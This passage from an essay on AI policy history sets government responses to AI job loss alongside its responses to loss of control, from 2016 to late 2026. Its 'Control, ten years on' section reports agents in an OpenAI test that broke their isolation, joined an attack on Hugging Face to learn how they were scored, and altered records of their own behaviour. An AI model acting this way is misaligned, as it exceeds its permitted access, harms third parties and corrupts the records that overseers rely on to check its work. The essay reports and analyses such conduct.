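Jason Matheny worked on both the 2016 plan and later AI policy. He had published a paper called "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007, and was running the intelligence agencies' research fund when he helped lead work on the plan. He later sat on the Trump administration's committee on AI and on the National Security Commission on AI, advised President Biden on technology and national security, and left in 2022 to run RAND. When concern about catastrophic risk appeared in the US government, he was often nearby, always in a science or security job.

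Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. The commission was mainly concerned with competition with China, but in its final report, in March 2021, it also asked NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to provide regularly updated standards and tests for judging how far people could trust AI systems.

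The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law two months before that report, as part of another defence bill. In the Act, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also called for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI's effects on the workforce. NIST published its framework in January 2023. The workforce study came out in late 2024, a year after the safety institute opened, so its findings could not have influenced the decision to create the institute.

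The institute inherited more from the framework. NIST had spent two years consulting companies and researchers on how to measure AI risks, and Elham Tabassi, who had led that work, became the institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety.

However, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. She had worked there on financial regulation and technology, including Biden's executive order on AI. Her appointment shows that economic officials contributed to the institute, although her job at the council was not a labour post.

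### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the institute's launch. The order dealt with both job loss and loss of control, but in different sections and through different agencies.

The Commerce Department had to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The rule applied at first to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any model then known had used. Officials gave three examples of what made a model dangerous: helping novices to make biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight", which is very close to loss of control. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

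In a separate section on workers, Biden gave the Council of Economic Advisers six months to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The labour secretary had the same time to report on whether federal programmes such as unemployment insurance could support workers displaced by AI. The secretary also had to write principles for employers on using AI without harming their staff.

The order is good evidence that a government can take up both dangers at once, but weaker evidence that concern about one led to the other. Deleting the section on workers would not require any change to the rules on dangerous models, and the officials responsible for each had little need to talk to each other. The order asked for guidance on generative AI, and NIST later responded with the risk profile that left out job loss. The agency apparently still regarded unemployment as another department's subject.

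In the labour reports, officials asked whether existing programmes could cope with displaced workers, much as their predecessors had in 2016. For dangerous models, they had to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War.

### The OECD's programme on AI and work

The best case that labour policy contributed to the catastrophic-risk bodies is at the international level. In 2020 the OECD began a programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills. Germany's labour ministry, which had earlier run the Work 4.0 consultation, paid for the programme.

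Much of the programme was ordinary labour research, some of it very good. Researchers surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. Most workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, but about three in five worried about losing their jobs to it within ten years.

Another part of the work had wider uses. To find out which skills people would still need, researchers had to compare AI's abilities with people's. They asked experts to judge how well AI could do on tests designed for humans, and later developed scales for nine abilities, including language, problem-solving, creativity and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and the highest roughly matches or exceeds the full range of human performance. If AI reached the top level in language but only the second in handling objects, a labour ministry might conclude that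 translators need help sooner than plumbers. An official watching for AGI would learn from the same results that AI was still some way from matching people in every ability.

In this case, funding from a labour ministry helped produce a tool for monitoring progress towards AGI, as the groundwork view would predict. President Obama's science council had wanted something similar when it asked how the government could tell that General AI was approaching.

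However, the OECD published the scales in 2025, well after Britain and the United States had founded their institutes. The institutes also needed to know whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon or could deceive its operators, which a score for general language ability doesn't show. The OECD's main work on AI principles and longer-term risks came from its science and technology directorate, although staff can easily share ideas across the organisation.

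Germany does not fit the groundwork view well. Its labour ministry had probably done more on AI and work than any other, yet the country was not among the early founders of safety institutes. Kraus lists Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea as countries that founded institutes or planned to, and adds Australia, France and the EU as members of the network that the United States announced in 2024. Germany took part only through the EU. Concern about jobs may have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk, but Germany also had fewer prominent researchers on extinction risk than Britain and could leave some of the work to the EU.

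### The bodies in late 2026

Both institutes have moved closer to the centre of government and changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for it to his own office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A new AI Taskforce there runs the government's AI strategy, with growth and better public services as its main aims. Ministers again named the vaccine taskforce as a model.

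The British institute is well regarded. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Its leaders still come from the circles that produced the 2023 taskforce. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) identifies Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, as one of its two directors. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

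In late November the directors warned Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain. A public body was thus telling the prime minister that the long-term risk, which the government had promised five years earlier to take seriously, might be close. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted an agreement on AI among the G20 countries.

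The American institute has had a harder time. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its requests to the labour secretary. It kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) later announced that Trump had ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

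CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

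It has not stopped work altogether. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). But the White House has given a prominent role to a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

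| Body | Parent | Kind of parent | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI, 2018 | UK business and digital departments | Industry and technology | Absorbed by the science department in 2023 |
| AI Council, 2019 | UK sector deal | Industry and technology | Wound up in 2023 |
| Foundation Model Taskforce, 2023 | UK science department | Science and technology | Became the AI Safety Institute |
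| AI Safety Institute, UK, 2023 | The taskforce | Science, with security advisers | AI Security Institute, under the prime minister's office |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018 | Congress, through a defence law | Security | Closed in 2021 |
| AI Safety Institute, US, 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and standards | CAISSI, with an acting head |

### How much of the groundwork came from jobs

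None of the catastrophic-risk bodies grew out of a labour body. The institutes' staff came mainly from AI research, AI companies, standards work and national security. Britain paid for its taskforce with new money, and the strongest legal power in either country came from a defence law. The evidence on staff, money and powers in these two countries gives almost no support to the groundwork view, at least if it means that concern about unemployment laid the groundwork.

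The view is stronger if it covers all earlier AI policy. Without the 2020 act and the framework that followed, NIST would have been a less obvious place to put a safety institute. Britain's Office for AI gave extinction-risk researchers a place to send proposals, and it included their concern in a national strategy 14 months before ChatGPT's release. Governments had created most of these offices and policies to promote AI, set standards for it or compete with China. The offices also dealt with job loss, which may have helped justify them, but they would probably have existed without it.

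Concern about jobs may still have made people readier to accept government action on AI, an effect that an institutional history would largely miss. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the two in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created, with four inspectors for thousands of mills, because earlier laws protecting child workers had gone largely unenforced. He used it to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, then turned to people's anxiety about their jobs and to the AI Security Institute. This was a good argument for the institute, but the institute already existed. A similar speech from 2021 or 2023, by someone who helped found one of these institutes, would be much better evidence that concern about jobs had helped to create it.

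## How participants and later writers judge the choice

On 30 October 2023, hours after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Barack Obama talked to The Verge about his own administration's work on AI. He had asked John Holdren, his science adviser, and John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, to bring experts together, and they produced a big report in his last year in office. He recalled that people had thought AI was very promising but that "we may be over hyping how quick it's gonna come". He said that by 2023 even the developers were starting to realise that it was moving faster than they had imagined.

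He had also changed his mind about what to tell workers. During his presidency, people said that the answer to low wages was retraining and that everyone should become a coder. He now saw "a little bit of naivete" in that. If AI could write code better than all but the best programmers, young people would need different advice. He thought the country might have to pay nurses, teachers and childcare workers more, and perhaps shorten the working week so that people could share jobs.

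Obama had revised both the timetable for AI and the favourite remedy for job loss. He now wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, with independent checks, so that "rogue programs" did not hack into the financial system, but he did not say that his officials should have put loss of control first.

In September 2026 Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, while President Trump played down the need to slow its development, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). At Colgate University in New York State that month, Obama said that nobody can entirely rule out a superintelligence escaping human control, but that other dangers worry him more, according to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026). One was that a system with no bad intentions might carry out an instruction disastrously. For example,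 a system told to maximise investment returns might cause a blackout because that would increase them.

That closely resembles Nick Bostrom's paper clip story, which is about loss of control. Obama still presents himself as more worried about practical problems than about machines taking over, as he did in 2016, but one of the practical problems he cites is now the one safety researchers were warning him about. He also tends to mention jobs and safety together. When he spoke to young leaders, he named job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks for AI-made content as the issues to press, according to the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*.

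### Objections from 2016

Some people criticized the White House's view of AI as soon as its report came out, so the criticism isn't all hindsight. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to a passage comparing AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, used a quiz to suggest that the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were a better comparison. He suspected that officials knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. That was a guess, and the report's open discussion of human extinction makes it less likely.

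Another critique, HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the claim that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. The article called it promising that the administration was thinking about AI at all, but said officials were betting that Elon Musk's warnings were not worth worrying about yet. MIRI, which had spent years on the problem, was much happier with the report, perhaps because it had expected less.

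### The case that 2023 was the mistake

Other writers think governments went wrong later, when they started listening to warnings about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. A few years earlier, he writes, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean "actual, proven risks" such as discrimination. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives found a better method: they talked about future catastrophes, so that present harms looked small and only the companies seemed able to control what they had made.

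His best example is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Britain's new safety institute also depended on companies agreeing to hand over their models. So politicians did, at first, warn of grave danger while demanding little of the companies, as one would expect if the companies had planned it.

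But Kayser-Bril infers the plan from who benefited, and he admits that the executives more likely just noticed that the story worked. He also writes, wrongly, that US government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. The council had described human extinction as the worst case and explained why it was setting that danger aside. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had given similar warnings decades before these companies existed. If executives hoped to escape regulation, they had little success, since California and the EU now require developers to address loss of control specifically. A danger can also still be real when an executive exaggerates it for profit.

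His standard also counts against the officials he praises, because mass unemployment from AI was not a proven risk in 2016 either. A government that wrote only about documented harms would have dropped most of what it said about jobs, as well as what it said about superintelligence.

James Lewis, who directed the technology programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, rejects both the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of mass unemployment. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* he calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and lists it among a long series of panics, including a 1964 prediction of an age of famine. He thinks the fear of unemployment is the best example of exaggeration leading to bad policy because, he argues, automation has always created more jobs than it destroyed. On his view, officials were right to dismiss loss of control and should have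 dismissed mass unemployment too. He might still have liked many of the officials' proposals, since he says the real difficulties are sharing the new wealth and helping people move from old jobs to new ones.

In another piece, *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* (CSIS), Lewis compares fears about AI to the belief in witches, which educated people also held. He objects to rules that address predicted rather than actual harm, because he thinks they discourage small companies and stifle innovation.

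Lewis is right that alarming predictions have a poor record, and anyone making a new one should have to explain why it is different. But no record of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. He makes an exception for nuclear war, a real danger that people reduced by dismantling weapons, which suggests that people can prevent some disasters by believing the warnings. One of the predictions he counts as failed also looks fairly good. He mocks a pundit who wrote in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and puts the Covid-19 toll at 7 million. That figure covers only confirmed deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

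His argument about jobs is stronger, though he relies too much on Keynes, who expected technological unemployment but thought it would be temporary. Waiting for actual harm before making rules is a defensible policy for job losses, because a government can still help people after they lose their jobs.

### Jobs, ten years on

Jason Furman said in 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual American economy with one in which companies had not rushed to build data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which creates few American jobs, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including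 the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent and lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

By Furman's estimate, AI has so far raised US employment, because companies are building and people with valuable shares are spending. The estimate leaves out what worried officials, machines taking over people's work. If this displacement had added 0.2 percentage points to unemployment while the boom took away 0.3, the rate would still have fallen. Furman also warns that the estimate comes from one model and is "not the definitive truth".

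Productivity offers a rough check on whether AI has replaced large numbers of workers. If it had done so without reducing output, output per worker would have jumped. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

Economists at the Federal Reserve have looked for displacement more directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later, because most firms were not using AI intensively, or at all. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, and the models have improved since.

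Other labour figures are easy to mistake for the beginning of mass displacement. In February 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) that job creation had been close to zero over the previous year. He added that the labour force had hardly grown either, and that unemployment was near its normal long-run level. When few extra people are looking for work, an economy can stop adding jobs without leaving more people unemployed.

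AI has not yet caused the large job losses that officials thought were near, and it may be affecting different workers first. The White House expected lower-wage workers, such as drivers and cashiers, to suffer most. In recent talks, Obama has instead mentioned coders and young lawyers, though the 47 percent estimate had put software developers among the safest workers. A government that had spent the decade retraining truck drivers as programmers would have moved them into work that AI may disrupt sooner.

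Furman's results also point to a threat to jobs that nobody was writing about in 2016. If disappointment with AI ended the data-centre boom and share prices fell, the model would give roughly the opposite result, but faster, with growth about half a percentage point lower in the first year. That slowdown might eliminate more American jobs than AI has so far.

### Control, ten years on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety organisation to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. The agents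 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents' aim was fairly petty. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They also tried to alter the records of their own behaviour, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the records that METR checked.

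METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators had six days on the premises and far more material than they could read, so they depended heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI shared over a thousand full records but could remove confidential information from the published account. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

It is unclear whether this was loss of control. The agents certainly acted against the intentions of the people running them, but loss of control also means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems, and this attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, so the ending is not good evidence that OpenAI had the attack under control. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a catastrophic loss of control, which are ability, tendency and access. All three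 were present in July on a small scale.

The incident supports one part of the 2016 report surprisingly well. Agents that try to falsify their records to get a better mark behave much like the report's cleaning robot, which disables its own vision to avoid seeing mess. Officials were right that research on such failures would matter for more capable systems, but less right about how long people had to do it.

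### Judging a forecast before it expires

John Holdren and Megan Smith thought human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. That period runs until 2036, so their forecast has not failed, but it looks much worse than it did. The council was doubtful partly because engineers seemed to need separate methods for each task, and a single kind of model now writes software, drafts legal memos and breaks into computer systems. Carollo and colleagues cite the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the mathematical questions that carry a million-dollar prize, as a sign that AI is speeding up research.

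Officials also expected job loss to arrive well before any serious trouble controlling AI. So far the order has been closer to the reverse. By late 2026 economists were still looking for clear effects on employment, while hundreds of AI agents had already ignored their instructions and attacked a company. Clear effects could appear quickly, since firms are still learning to use AI and most of the effect on jobs may be ahead.

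A bad outcome doesn't prove that a judgement was unreasonable, just as a house fire doesn't prove that the owner was wrong to think a fire unlikely. It makes more sense to ask what officials could have known at the time. They had the scepticism of the largest AI society, and sixty years of predictions that had come too early. But they also had the survey they cited, in which the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machines by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points passes through about 41 percent in 2036:

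10 + 40 × (14 / 18) ≈ 41

Few people would describe a 41 percent chance as "very unlikely". Officials had reasons to discount the survey, since many respondents were already interested in AGI. Holdren and Smith's forecast was a reasonable best guess, but they were still much more confident in it than their own evidence justified.

Likewise, whether AI displaces millions of people in 2028 or never does, the outcome will not make officials' interest in retraining in 2016 any wiser or more foolish.

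### Were there ever two separate risks?

Obama, Kayser-Bril and Lewis all treat job loss and loss of control as different subjects. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the first could produce a slow version of the second, without any machine rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies, governments and cultures, that mostly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
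2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can lobby for laws that make it richer.
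6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case they cannot meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. People in rich countries can easily buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customers earn money too. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, so businesses have had good reason to make what workers want. Governments similarly need people to pay taxes and to work as soldiers, clerks and police, and the police might refuse an outrageous order.

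Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil revenue as a partial example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A government that can pay its bills without taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would be in much the same position. Its citizens might live comfortably for a long time and still be unable to make it respond when they wanted something changed.

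Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if the government kept AI companies in check. If the companies took most of the income, the government could tax them and pay everybody a basic income. The researchers say this would relieve poverty, but people would then depend on the government for income and lose their economic influence over it.

The main objection is that people would fight back much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in such scenarios every reaction makes the problem worse. Societies slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", though they have usually resisted new machines that threatened people's livelihoods. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, voters or unions might turn against AI long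 before it had replaced them. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "Not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. That explains how resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it will. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process is likely to run to the end, but it is less reassuring if people resist late. Workers can win concessions by striking only while somebody needs their work, so opposition that would succeed early on might fail twenty years later.

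Other researchers have started to include the idea in lists of catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the displacement of human labour as one event on the path to a gradual loss of control. Much of the prevention would involve managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, which is ordinary work for a social ministry.

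If the argument is right, officials in the 2010s studied the correct subject too narrowly. They asked how displaced workers would get an income and what new skills they would need. Those questions cover a truck driver who becomes a care worker, since other people still need her work, but not a person whom no employer needs. Training cannot help that person if machines do every job better, and a basic income would replace the lost wages but not the bargaining power that came with them. Members of the European Parliament argued in 2017 about whether a basic income was affordable and whether it belonged in their text. By this argument, they should also have asked what would stop a later government from cutting the basic income.

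Officials could have measured some of this gradual loss of control with tools they had. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, which statistical offices already publish, along with AI's share and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make. A labour ministry would have been well suited to this work, so gradual loss of control fits existing institutions far better than sudden loss of control does.

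But it would be unfair to blame officials in 2016 for missing an argument that appeared in 2025, even though parts of it were much older. The argument also assumes AI that can outdo people at nearly all mental work, so an official who thought General AI was decades away would have put off this danger along with the other one. A government that had taken it up would have been no better prepared for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were not replacing people.
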